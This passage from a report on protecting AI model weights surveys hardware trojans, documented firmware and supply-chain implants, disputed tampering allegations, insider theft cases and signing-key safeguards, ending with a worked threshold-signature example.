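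Infrared imaging is better at finding larger additions. bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) considers hidden memory that a program can access only by sending a secret sequence. This memory could hold a stolen key or malicious code. Without inspection, an attacker could hide several kilobytes in a small chip. The post estimates that inspecting a 22 nm chip reduces the limit to a few dozen bytes at most. That is still enough for a 256-bit key, which takes 32 bytes.

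X-rays can show finer detail in three dimensions without damaging the chip, but the technique needs a particle accelerator and, according to the blog, takes about three hours to scan 20 cubic micrometres.

Electrical fingerprinting compares a chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions with those of a chip known to be clean, and requires no imaging. Becker and colleagues put the detection limit at trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the whole design. If that ratio held for an H100, a trojan of up to about eight million transistors could go unnoticed, and the A2 trojan needed only a handful. The method also needs a clean chip for comparison, but if the foundry altered a mask, every chip printed from it has the same trojan and the same fingerprint.

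| Method | Destroys the chip | What the inspector needs | Main obstacle with an accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope images | Yes | Layout file | Years of microscope time; lookalike cells |
| Images that show dopants | Yes | Layout file | Slower and more expensive still |
| Infrared through the back | No | Reference image or layout file | Each spot covers about 100 transistors |
| X-ray imaging | No | Particle accelerator | Far too slow for a whole chip |
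| Power and timing fingerprint | No | Known clean chip | Misses anything under millions of transistors |
| Scan chains and functional tests | No | Manufacturer's test patterns | Can't try every input; a trojan can recognise the test |

### How many chips to inspect

Since the most reliable methods destroy the chip, a buyer can only inspect a sample. If a fraction *p* of a large delivery is altered and the buyer inspects *n* chips chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip follows the same formula as rechecking a model's answers:

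1 − (1 − p)^n

| Altered chips | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| All of them | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| A single chip in a fleet of 100,000 | 95,000 |

These figures assume that an inspection never misses a trojan. If inspections miss half of them, the buyer needs about twice as many inspections. Even the first row is demanding for accelerators. At the speed of the 2023 study, 3,000 inspections would take more than 10,000 years of microscope time.

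Sampling works fairly well against a changed mask, because the foundry prints the same trojan on every chip. It works poorly against an attacker who wants a particular model's weights, who may need only one server that loads them. If one processor in a fleet of 100,000 is altered, destroying 3,000 to inspect them gives a 3% chance of finding it. If eight accelerators in one server are altered, the chance of finding at least one is about 22%.

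Making a trojan for a single server is harder. The foundry would have to print at least one wafer from altered masks, and somebody would then have to get those chips into the right machine. A technician who replaces faulty parts could install them, so guarding spare parts and checking serial numbers is likely to help more than inspecting chips under a microscope.

### Faulty chips that pass every test

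Even without an attacker, factories ship some chips that calculate incorrectly. In 2021, Google engineers reported in *Cores that don't count* that they were finding a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. Alibaba's researchers tested more than a million processors and reported in 2023 that 3.61 per 10,000 caused silent data corruption. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 processors should expect about 36 faulty ones.

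These chips passed because a factory has little time to test each one, and many of the faults appear only with certain instructions, data or temperatures. Accelerators have the same problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed six of them to silent data corruption. The true number of faults may have been higher, since a wrong result that doesn't stop the job is easy to miss.

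Factory tests that can miss accidental defects are weak protection against defects designed to avoid them. Natural faults also make deliberate ones harder to recognise. Yang and colleagues showed that their trigger could be tuned to work only at low temperatures, or only on some of the chips made, which is also how many natural faults behave. An operator who finds a processor giving wrong answers will normally take it out of service and ask for a replacement. Examining every such processor under a microscope would be a poor use of money, because nearly all of them are certain to have only natural faults.

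Screening for silent data corruption is worthwhile because it protects training runs, and it would also catch a trojan that noticeably disrupted ordinary calculations. But a trojan that leaks a key or weakens a random number generator leaves those calculations correct, so repeating them would never reveal it.

### Why an attacker might not bother

For most attackers, a hardware trojan is a poor choice. They would have to get into a chip company or foundry years before the chip reaches a data centre, without knowing who will use it or for which model. They couldn't fix a mistake or remove the evidence after manufacture. They would still need a way to run a program on the server and send the weights out. Someone who uses a BMC flaw, or recruits an employee who can already read the files, can start this year and adapt if the plan fails. Huang adds that even imperfect inspection makes an expensive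 trojan less attractive, because the attacker might lose it. In 2014 Becker and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. Later public allegations about shipped products remain disputed.

The argument is weaker when the attacker is a state. Dorschel and colleagues assume one person with access to the files at the right moment, who needs no help from the rest of the foundry and changes two or three cells. Getting that access is the hard part, but intelligence services can place or recruit people over many years. The reward could also be large, because most AI data centres use a few chip designs and one trojan might reach several companies' models. Guo and Tomlinson list back doors installed by states among supply chain threats, and warn that demand for AI hardware has shortened development cycles and left its supply chain poorly secured.

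An attacker's interest in trojans also depends on the other defences. As long as many servers have unpatched BMCs and staff can copy weights with ordinary tools, money for inspecting accelerators would be better spent elsewhere. An AI company that had closed those routes would have more reason to worry about tampered chips, and could start with the small ones that hold keys and check firmware. Huang suggests making such chips on a 22 or 28 nm process, which is fast enough for the job and still coarse enough to inspect.

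### Chips that rival states must both trust

This problem is harder for governments that want to limit AI development by treaty, because each would have to rely on chips that the other side or its allies may have designed or made. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance. One method is to rerun part of a declared training job in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it, though they call such infrastructure "a tall order". Another is to evaluate a rival's model inside a TEE, but they doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. They are more hopeful about measures that need less trust in chips, such as letting inspectors into data centres to count the accelerators and install cameras.

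Petrie and Aarne propose an auditable processor so that the accelerator does not have to be trusted. In their preferred design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through this processor, which could possibly replace the accelerator's network card. The two states would then need to agree on one fairly simple chip instead of one with tens of billions of transistors. Each could pick units at random from the same batch, inspect them destructively under its own microscopes and install the rest.

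Inspecting a sample of chips is better suited to detecting a hidden training run than to protecting weights. A state that wanted to hide a large training run would probably have to tamper with thousands of devices, and if 1% of all devices were altered, 299 reliable inspections would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A spy can steal the weights by altering a single device. The auditable processor also leaves the accelerator unverified, even though the weights have to be decrypted there.

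## Recorded and disputed cases of firmware and supply chain tampering

In the best-documented cases outside laboratories, attackers have tampered with firmware and with equipment in transit, not with chip circuits. The evidence is strongest where researchers have obtained the malicious code or the altered part and published their findings. Official documents can be just as convincing about what an agency did, but they tend to omit the targets and the technique. Accounts from unnamed sources are the weakest evidence because outsiders can't check them.

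### Implants that researchers have examined

*Equation Group* (2015), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes a group of attackers, active since at least 2001, that had tools for rewriting drive firmware. Kaspersky didn't name a government, but one codename in the malware also appears in leaked documents about NSA hacking that *Der Spiegel* published.

Kaspersky recovered two versions of a Windows module that replaced a drive's firmware by sending the drive commands, many of them undocumented. The older version could reprogram six categories of drive and the newer one 12, from makers including Seagate, Western Digital, Samsung, Toshiba and Micron. The attackers selected target drives by serial number. Their firmware survived formatting and reinstallation of the operating system and gave them hidden storage on the drive.

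Such hidden storage would probably be more useful to a thief for holding a password or a data key than for holding a terabyte of model weights. The attackers also needed control of the operating system before they could reprogram the drive, so the implant helped them stay on a computer they had already broken into.

The modules have timestamps from 2010 and 2013. If these are genuine, the older version went unreported for almost five years. Kaspersky found the group partly by luck. Its researchers were studying a spying program on a computer in the Middle East that four other known groups had also infected, and they noticed a module that belonged to none of them.

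trulycrisp, in *Drive Firmware Security*, points out a gap in this evidence. Kaspersky published details of the installers but never documented the firmware they put on the drives. The installers are good evidence that the group could alter drives, but what the altered drives did afterwards is partly guesswork.

*LoJax* (2018), by the Slovak security company ESET, documents a UEFI implant more completely. ESET linked the implant with high confidence to the group known as Sednit or Fancy Bear, which the US Justice Department blames for hacking the Democratic National Committee before the 2016 election. The targets were mostly government bodies in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe.

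The attackers took the idea from LoJack, a legitimate anti-theft program with a firmware component that reinstalls it if a thief wipes the computer. One of their tools copied the contents of the motherboard's flash chip into a file. Another added a malicious module to the copy and wrote it back to the chip. Each time the computer started, the module could install an altered version of LoJack's software on the Windows drive, even if the drive had been replaced. The tools worked only if the flash chip's write protection was flawed or misconfigured.

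Altered copies of the LoJack software had been circulating since at least early 2017. Arbor Networks, another security company, described them in May 2018, but the firmware implant became public only with ESET's report that September. Beside some of the copies, attackers had left a tool that collected details of a computer's firmware, and ESET found the implant by following up that tool. ESET confirmed the implant in the firmware of just one computer, but it had both the infected firmware and the tools that probably installed it, which makes this the best-documented of the implants.

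iLOBleed is the case closest to an AI data centre, because it infected BMCs. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021) reports that Amnpardaz, a security firm in Tehran, had investigated several attacks on Iranian organisations since 2020 and found malicious code in iLO, HPE's BMC. The code was disguised as a module of the normal firmware. It stayed in place when an administrator tried to update the firmware, because it faked the installation and displayed the new version number.

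The attackers had full control of the infected servers but apparently used it only to wipe disks. They set the malware to repeat the wipe at intervals, so a reinstalled server would lose its data again. Amnpardaz found the malware after the attackers had already decided to destroy the data. A thief who only copied files might have stayed hidden for longer.

Nobody knows when or how the attackers first got in. HPE (2022) replied that the vulnerability affected only the fourth generation of iLO and that the company had released a fix in 2017. If the attackers used that flaw, the victims had left it unpatched for about three years. The evidence is weaker than for LoJax because it comes from one firm, which shared no other information about the victims, as SecurityWeek noted.

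In September 2025, Cisco and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described attackers who had altered the startup code of some older Cisco firewalls to keep their access through restarts and software upgrades. US officials believed the attackers had been able to do this since at least 2024. The affected models predate Cisco's introduction of secure boot on these products. CISA also listed the AMI flaw CVE-2024-54085 in 2025. That flaw affects equipment much closer to AI servers, but CISA published no details of any victim or implant.

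### Equipment intercepted in transit

The best evidence of interdiction is an NSA newsletter from June 2010, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets*. It describes how staff intercepted servers and routers being shipped to the agency's targets, took them to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", repackaged them and sent them on. In one case, a beacon contacted the NSA after several months, and the agency used it to get further into the device and survey the network. The head of the department responsible, who wrote the newsletter, called such operations "some of the most productive" of the NSA's hacking unit.

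The journalist Glenn Greenwald published an NSA document on this practice, with a photograph of staff opening a package, in his May 2014 book *No Place to Hide*. A leak, rather than a customer's discovery of an implant, thus made the practice public nearly four years after the newsletter. Maass adds in *Core Secrets* that later documents suggest clandestine agents in the field may also have carried out such work.

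The newsletter is strong evidence that the NSA did this, since the agency was describing its own work to its own staff, but it is weak evidence of how. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* concluded that the material contained nothing about specific Cisco products, the implants or new vulnerabilities. Cisco's customers therefore had nothing definite to look for in equipment they already owned.

Cisco also began shipping some equipment to decoy addresses, according to Schneier's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015). This helps against an agency that selects packages by destination, but it would do little against an insider at the manufacturer or shipping company who knows the real customer.

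A chip trojan would be hard to target because the attacker would need to know in advance which server will load a valuable model. A beacon also solves this problem, because the attacker can alter several servers, wait for the beacons to report from inside the network, and then choose a target. The operator can interfere with this by blocking outgoing connections from servers and their BMCs. Attestation when the equipment arrives should reveal altered firmware if the altered part is measured, but it could miss an added component.

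### What the certificates stolen from NVIDIA could sign

In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network and took employee credentials and internal files, about a terabyte of data by the group's account. Two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates leaked with their private keys. Within days, security researchers found malware that carried NVIDIA's signature.

Both certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows could still load drivers signed with them because Microsoft exempts some old certificates to keep old hardware working. Drivers run with the operating system's own privileges, so an attacker who already had administrator rights on a Windows computer could use a stolen certificate to sign a driver, gain those privileges and disable the computer's security software.

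The thieves could not use the certificates to sign firmware for NVIDIA's accelerators, which check it against separate keys, or to sign the reference values that verifiers use in attestation. Most AI servers run Linux, which doesn't use these Windows certificates to decide whether to load a driver. The theft is therefore a poor example of an attack on accelerators, but it shows that outsiders can steal signing keys from a major chip company.

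Attackers can often use drivers that are already signed instead of stealing a certificate. LoJax's tools reached the flash chip through a properly signed driver from RWEverything, a free utility for reading and changing low-level settings. The Equation group exploited a flaw in a signed driver from CloneCD, a disc-copying program. Researchers had known about the flaw since 2009, but nobody had revoked the driver's signature when Kaspersky wrote its report in 2015. Operators can block such drivers by name, but only after somebody has identified them.

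### Bloomberg's reports about Supermicro

In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on server motherboards made by Supermicro. EnterpriseTech's *Supermicro* (2018) summarises the report's central claim that in 2015 Amazon found a microchip on its servers that was hardly bigger than a grain of rice and wasn't in the boards' original design. Bloomberg also named Apple among the companies affected.

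In principle, a chip on the wires between a BMC and its flash memory could change the code as it loads. But the companies denied the report in unusual detail. In AIwire (2018), Amazon denied that it knew of malicious chips or hardware modifications when it acquired Elemental, whose servers were in question, or that it had worked with the FBI on the matter. Supermicro said no government agency had ever contacted it about the claims.

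CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both had "no reason to doubt" the companies. This is weaker support than it sounds, because an agency can have no reason to doubt a statement it hasn't investigated.

Supermicro then commissioned an outside investigation. Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, cites a person familiar with the work who identified the investigators as Nardello & Co. According to Supermicro (2018), they tested a representative sample of boards, including the type shown in the article alleging tampering, boards bought by the companies that article named, and newer boards. The investigators found no malicious hardware. Supermicro paid for the review, and a sample can easily miss tampering aimed at a few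 customers, but the result counts against any claim that altered boards were common.

The same reporters returned to the subject in February 2021. Robertson and Riley (2021), in *The Long Hack*, make three main claims:

- In 2010 the US Defense Department found thousands of its servers sending network data to China, because of code hidden in the chips that handle startup.
- In 2014 Intel discovered that a Chinese group had got into its network through one server, which had downloaded malware from a supplier's update site.
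- In 2015 the FBI warned several companies about an extra chip that Chinese operatives had concealed in one manufacturer's servers.

Only the claim about the FBI clearly involves an added chip. DatacenterDynamics also says the Defense Department's case involved secret chips, but code hidden in startup chips would be altered firmware. The Intel claim is the most plausible of the three because it requires only a compromised update site. In the 2020 SolarWinds case, attackers distributed malware through a supplier's updates.

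Supermicro (2021) called the new article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations" and quoted the NSA as saying it could not confirm the incident it had been asked about. AppleInsider's *SuperMicro server spy chip story returns, with no more proof than before* objected that the new sources had been "briefed" on the matter and had no first-hand knowledge. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, was also unconvinced.

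Neither Bloomberg report came with a board that outsiders could examine. Supermicro's boards are common on the second-hand market, and the 2018 article gave many researchers a reason to look for the chip. If tampering had been widespread, somebody should have produced an example by now. Bloomberg stood by its 2018 story, and its sources may have misunderstood something real. A very small operation remains possible, but the public evidence for one is poor, and these reports shouldn't count as a documented case of hardware implants.

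### China's questions about the H20

The best-known allegation about an AI accelerator concerns NVIDIA's H20, which the company designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the chip. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator was concerned that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely. A remote off switch could stop a model from running, but it wouldn't let anyone steal the weights.

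NVIDIA denied the allegation the same evening. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that its GPUs do not have such functions and should not have them. The company was also responding to American proposals to require built-in controls on exported chips, which had given China an understandable reason to ask about such functions.

A denial can't settle the question, since a manufacturer can't easily prove that a function is absent. Gu and colleagues found more than a thousand register fields with no public explanation in the H100, which belongs to the same generation as the H20. That is normal for a complicated chip and isn't evidence of a back door. NVIDIA also signs the firmware, so even a chip with no back door could gain a new function through a later update.

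The regulator's notice doesn't describe any code, test or altered chip that others could check. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that a summons isn't normally a penalty under Chinese law, so it isn't a finding against the company. No public finding appears to have followed.

Since then, the dispute has mostly been about whether Chinese companies should buy NVIDIA's chips at all. *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that in August 2025 Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. In September the same regulator barred companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance from testing NVIDIA's RTX Pro 6000D.

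In January 2026 the restrictions were extended to the more powerful H200. Chinese customs agents were told not to let it into the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims*. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* also reports that shipments were held up after the US approved sales. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* puts Chinese orders for 2026 at about two million H200s, nearly three times NVIDIA's stock, so buyers were evidently less worried than their government. China also wants to develop its own chip industry, so the restrictions are weak evidence that it found any tampering.

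The regulator has raised a more specific question about optional NVIDIA software that estimates where a chip is. According to Tom's Hardware, the software relies partly on network delay. A reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of a request must come from less than 1,500 km away, because nothing travels faster than light. NVIDIA presents the software as a management tool and says the company can't use it to control or deactivate chips. A model's owner might welcome such a check, because attestation alone doesn't reveal a server's location, but a government that distrusts NVIDIA could reasonably see it as surveillance.

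### Counterfeit and rebuilt accelerators

Fraud is a much better-established motive for altering accelerators than espionage. In *AI's hidden attack surface*, Osborne (2026) warns of counterfeit chips entering global distribution channels. Workshops in China have rebuilt NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming cards with 48 GB of memory instead of the original 24 GB to run larger AI models. These workshops want to sell a more useful card, and nothing suggests that they want the weights their customers load onto it.

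These cards do show that people outside the manufacturer can take an accelerator apart, change it and sell it in working order. A spy could use the same skills and sellers. Buying directly from the manufacturer greatly reduces this risk, but companies that can't get enough chips, or can't legally import them, are more likely to turn to resellers.

Attestation should expose a counterfeit data centre accelerator, because a fake chip has no key that NVIDIA has certified. It works less well against a genuine chip on an altered board. The chip still has its own key and can run official firmware, so its report may be valid. The buyer would also have to inspect the board.

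### Whether such attacks are rare or seldom detected

None of the incidents above involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. Most took place before 2022, when few attackers had a reason to want such files. The small number of known cases could mean that attackers rarely tamper with firmware or hardware, or that victims rarely notice. How each case was discovered helps somewhat in deciding between these explanations.

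| Case | Best public evidence | How it came to light | Time before it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation group's drive firmware | Code of the installers | Researchers were studying a different infection | Almost five years |
| NSA interdiction | Internal newsletter | A leak | Nearly four years after the newsletter |
| LoJax | Code and one infected firmware image | Researchers followed up the attackers' other tools | About a year and a half |
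| iLOBleed | Code, analysed by one firm | A firm investigated attacks on servers | One to two years after the first known attacks |
| Chips on Supermicro boards | Mostly unnamed sources | Press reports | Not established |
| Back door in the H20 | A regulator's allegation | A public summons | Not established |

Firmware attacks are thought to be rare partly because they are difficult. Kaspersky explains that every drive model is different and that an attacker needs the manufacturer's internal documents to write new firmware for one. Most attackers can get what they want with ordinary malware or a stolen password. In 2018, ESET called attacks through UEFI "extremely rare".

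The Equation group seems to have used its drive module rarely, and Kaspersky's figures are better evidence of this than its opinion. Kaspersky counted more than 500 victims of the group but found the module on only a few of them. The module ran in Windows, where security software could detect it, so the comparison doesn't depend on inspecting drive firmware. It isn't conclusive, because the group's malware could delete itself and the attackers may have removed the module after using it.

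There is also a strong case that detection is poor. None of the four documented cases was discovered through an owner's routine firmware check. According to ESET, it was the only major provider of security software for ordinary computers with a dedicated UEFI scanner in 2018. ESET was promoting that scanner, but Amnpardaz made a similar complaint about BMCs three years later.

Kaspersky thought that the Equation group had probably infected tens of thousands of computers over the years, which gives a rough idea of how many cases may be missing. If the total was 20,000 to 50,000, the 500 or so that Kaspersky counted were between 1% and 2.5% of it. If Kaspersky detected the drive module at the same rate, three known victims would imply between 120 and 300 real ones. The detection rate for the module could easily be lower, since the group had good reason to hide its best tool more carefully.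 Even several thousand victims would be a tiny share of the world's computers.

Firmware attacks are therefore probably rare overall, and victims probably miss most of those that do happen. Their rarity is reassuring for an ordinary company but much less so for the developer of a leading AI model, because the average risk across all computers is a poor guide to the risk to a few servers that hold something a state badly wants. Kaspersky thought the Equation group kept its drive module for the most valuable victims or for very unusual circumstances, and a state that wants a frontier model might well count its developer among those victims.

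Operators could improve the record of tampering by reading the flash chips in their servers with equipment that doesn't rely on the server's own firmware, then comparing the contents with the manufacturer's files, allowing for settings that legitimately differ between machines. This doesn't destroy the hardware, unlike examining an accelerator under an electron microscope. A random sample would probably miss a single altered server or chip, so it makes more sense to check every server that loads the most valuable models.

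## Recorded cases of insider theft

Court records of insider theft at AI and chip companies mostly describe employees who copied documents they already had access to at work. They don't describe anyone stealing a firmware signing key, although a person who can sign firmware could do more harm with far less data.

### Linwei Ding and Google's chip documents

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Ding worked on software that helped GPUs run efficiently in Google's data centres. His job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that manages it and the AI models it supports.

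From May 2022 to May 2023, Ding copied text from internal documents into a notes application on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Google monitored and logged certain transfers, but copying the text this way helped Ding avoid immediate detection. The first indictment cited more than 500 files. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's later total as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages.

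The stolen documents covered Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its GPU systems and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* also lists Google's custom network card. Neither source mentions weights, firmware source code or signing keys. The network card material is the most relevant to stored weights because the card's design could help somebody look for flaws in it, though the design wouldn't let them install firmware that the card accepts as genuine.

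Google nearly discovered the theft in early December 2023, when it noticed Ding uploading more files to a second personal account. Ding told an investigator that the files were evidence of work done at Google, and signed a statement that all copies had been deleted. Google still didn't know about the earlier uploads. Three weeks later it learned that Ding had presented a start-up to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. Investigators searched Ding's network history only after this, and found the earlier uploads 19 months after the first one. By then Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. The FBI carried out its first search on 6 January.

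Google had most of what it needed to catch Ding earlier, since its network history still showed the uploads when someone later checked. Its response to the December alert was the weak point because it relied on Ding's own account. Camera footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance while Ding was in China.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that the evidence didn't show that Ding intended to benefit China's government or knew that the thefts would. At an earlier hearing, the judge had objected that prosecutors were using events from the autumn of 2023 to prove what Ding intended in April of that year.

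Ding received 12 months in prison for the remaining counts, each of which carried a maximum sentence of ten years. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges and that the US has imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four others. Ding is also appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

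### Photographs, storage devices and handwritten notes

A smaller case concerns Green Technology Investments, an Arizona company that services and rebuilds machines for testing semiconductors. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports that Guy Galanti, a senior manager, secretly sent photographs, information and software for a new design to someone who ran a competitor in Taiwan. The two deleted emails, created false invoices and used encrypted messages. Galanti pleaded guilty and in June 2026 was sentenced to time served (a little over nine months) and three years of supervised release.

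Several other employers and prosecutors have made similar accusations. The table gives the allegations as they stood when the cases became public.

| Company | Who allegedly took the material | Material | How it left | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (civil suit, August 2025) | An engineer about to join OpenAI | Confidential files about the Grok models | Copied to personal storage | A review of security logs |
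| Intel (civil suit, 2025) | A software engineer who was losing their job | About 18,000 files | Copied to a storage device, after Intel's controls had blocked an earlier attempt | Intel detected the transfer |
| TSMC (criminal case, August 2025) | A former engineer working for a supplier, with help from TSMC staff | Details of its 2 nm manufacturing process | Photographed | Monitoring of access to files |
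| Google and other chip companies (criminal case, February 2026) | Three engineers | Documents on processor security and cryptography | Sent through a messaging platform; some screens photographed | Google's monitoring, in one engineer's case |

South Korean prosecutors alleged in December 2025 that a former Samsung researcher had written out hundreds of steps of a memory-chip manufacturing process by hand, a method that file-transfer monitoring software would not detect.

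The public accusations in these cases are not mainly about weights, firmware source code or signing keys. The documents on processor security come closest, since they might help an attacker target the parts of a chip that guard keys. In most of these cases, the employer's own monitoring first detected the suspected theft, which is encouraging for operators who want to protect large files. But such monitoring is also one of the main ways these cases reach court, so people who evaded it are largely missing from the record.

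### What the court record leaves out

Court cases overrepresent careless thieves. The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official quoted by The Wire China, said that people in other cases had behaved similarly but less blatantly. Unlike an intelligence service, Ding gave presentations advertising experience with Google's technology to attract investors, and one of these presentations led to the discovery of the uploads.

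A made-up example shows how strong this bias could be. Suppose ten careless insiders and ten careful ones each steal something, and employers catch half of the careless ones but only one in 20 of the careful ones. On average, they would catch five careless thieves and half a careful one. Ten out of 11 known cases would involve carelessness, although half of all the thieves were careful.

The cases are also a poor guide to how an insider would steal weights. At about 3,000 characters a page, Ding's 14,000 pages come to roughly 42 MB of text. Kimi-K2.7-Code is about 14,000 times that size, which is too large to copy out through a notes application, and a transfer that large should be easier to notice. But an engineer who routinely moves models between systems could hide an illicit copy among legitimate ones.

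A person can pass on some secrets without leaving a record. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some techniques for building AI systems. The same is true of information that would help an attacker, such as which server loads a model or when a technician will replace that server's memory.

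A recruited firmware engineer could add a few lines of faulty code to a product they are paid to work on, and somebody else could exploit the flaw a year later. The engineer might not take anything. A technician could attach a device to a server's memory without downloading any documents. A company that designed its monitoring around Ding's case could miss both.

The closest well-documented example of a malicious developer comes from open-source software. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed to xz, a widely used compression library, for about two years and gained the authority to publish new versions. In early 2024 they published versions containing a back door that could give an attacker access to Linux servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it while investigating why some logins took about half a second longer than before. The back door had reached mostly test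 versions of Linux by then, but it might have spread much further if it had not slowed logins.

Operators still lack complete guidance on this kind of insider. Guo and Tomlinson leave personnel and the supply chain to a separate NIST initiative, even though both largely determine who can alter a server's firmware.

### Why a few people at a manufacturer matter so much

Secure boot accepts any firmware with a valid signature. A manufacturer may have thousands of engineers, but only a few people or automated systems can have an image signed, and their decisions affect every customer. A signature is at most a few kilobytes, and the private key that makes it can be as small as 32 bytes, so monitoring for large transfers would not detect someone taking either.

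There are two ways to misuse this power. Someone who steals the private key can sign malicious firmware anywhere and at any time. Secure boot would accept it, but attestation should expose it because its hash matches no published reference value. The other way is to get malicious code into an official release, which doesn't require stealing a key and passes both checks. The second route is probably more dangerous to encrypted weights, and storing the key more securely doesn't prevent it.

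Replacing a stolen firmware key can be very difficult. In 2023, attackers who had broken into the computer maker MSI published private keys, including some that the security company Binarly linked to Intel Boot Guard on more than 100 products. Boot Guard relies on a hash of the manufacturer's key permanently fixed in the hardware, so MSI couldn't just replace the key with an update. By contrast, Microsoft could block the certificates stolen from NVIDIA by changing Windows.

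Manufacturers have also made avoidable mistakes with keys. In 2024 Binarly reported that several brands, including Supermicro, had shipped products that relied on an AMI test key labelled "DO NOT TRUST". The private half of the key had leaked, so anyone who had it could bypass Secure Boot on those machines without an insider's help.

### Hardware modules and several approvers

The basic protection is to keep the signing key in a hardware security module. The build system sends the module a hash of the firmware and gets back a signature, so an engineer can use the key but can't copy it. Since June 2023, the certificate industry's rules have required this for publicly trusted code-signing certificates, like those that Windows relies on. The rules don't cover the keys that a chipmaker builds into its own devices.

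A hardware module signs any firmware an authorised account sends, including malware from an attacker who has taken over that account. Manufacturers can reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve each signature, preferably someone from another team with a different manager. They can also compare the module's count of signatures with the list of releases. If a company published 12 releases but the module made 13 signatures, the company needs to account for the extra one.

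Many signing systems also separate a root key from the keys used for everyday releases. The root key stays offline and signs only the keys beneath it. If a thief steals a release key, the manufacturer can use the root key to approve a replacement and revoke the stolen one. This works only if devices check for revoked keys, and a server that has been offline may not have received the revocation.

### A three-of-five signature

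If a single module holds the key, whoever controls that module controls the key. A threshold signature scheme splits the key among several people or machines and requires a set number of them to take part in each signature. The device still checks one ordinary signature against one public key.

Suppose a manufacturer wants any three of five people to be able to sign. A small example with remainders after division by 101 shows the method. The secret key is 42, and the system hides it in a curve with two random coefficients, 15 and 7:

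f(x) = 42 + 15x + 7x² (mod 101)

Each person receives one point on the curve:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 64 | 100 | 49 | 12 | 90 |

Three points determine a curve of this kind, and therefore the key, which is the curve's value at x = 0. An attacker with only two points learns nothing about the key, because for each of the 101 possible keys, exactly one such curve passes through both points and has that key as its value at x = 0.

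Now suppose that persons 1, 3 and 4 agree to sign. For these three, the rule for recovering the key is:

2 × 64 − 2 × 49 + 1 × 12 = 42

Calculating this in one place would expose the key, so they apply the rule to the signature instead. In a common type of signature, called Schnorr, the signer combines the key with a fresh random number *k* and a number *c* that depends on the firmware's hash:

signature = k + c × key (mod 101)

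This formula only adds and multiplies, so each person can calculate their own part. If *c* is 5:

| Person | Share | Multiplier | Random number | Part of the signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 2 | 10 | 10 + 5 × 2 × 64 = 44 (mod 101) |
| 3 | 49 | −2 | 20 | 20 − 5 × 2 × 49 = 35 (mod 101) |
| 4 | 12 | 1 | 30 | 30 + 5 × 1 × 12 = 90 (mod 101) |

The parts add up to 169, which leaves a remainder of 68 when divided by 101. Someone who had the whole key would get the same result, since the random numbers add up to 60 and 60 + 5 × 42 also leaves 68. But nobody had to assemble the key. Real systems use numbers of about 256 bits and extra steps to stop a dishonest participant from manipulating the random numbers. FROST, a protocol the Internet Research Task Force published in 2024, works this way. The participants can also create the shares jointly, so that no one ever knows the whole key.

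The benefit can be large. If each person has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, whether corrupt or hacked, the chance that at least three of the five are compromised is about 0.12%. The manufacturer can also lose two shares and still sign. But the risks are rarely independent. Five engineers in one office may use the same software and answer to the same manager, and a government could compel them all at once.

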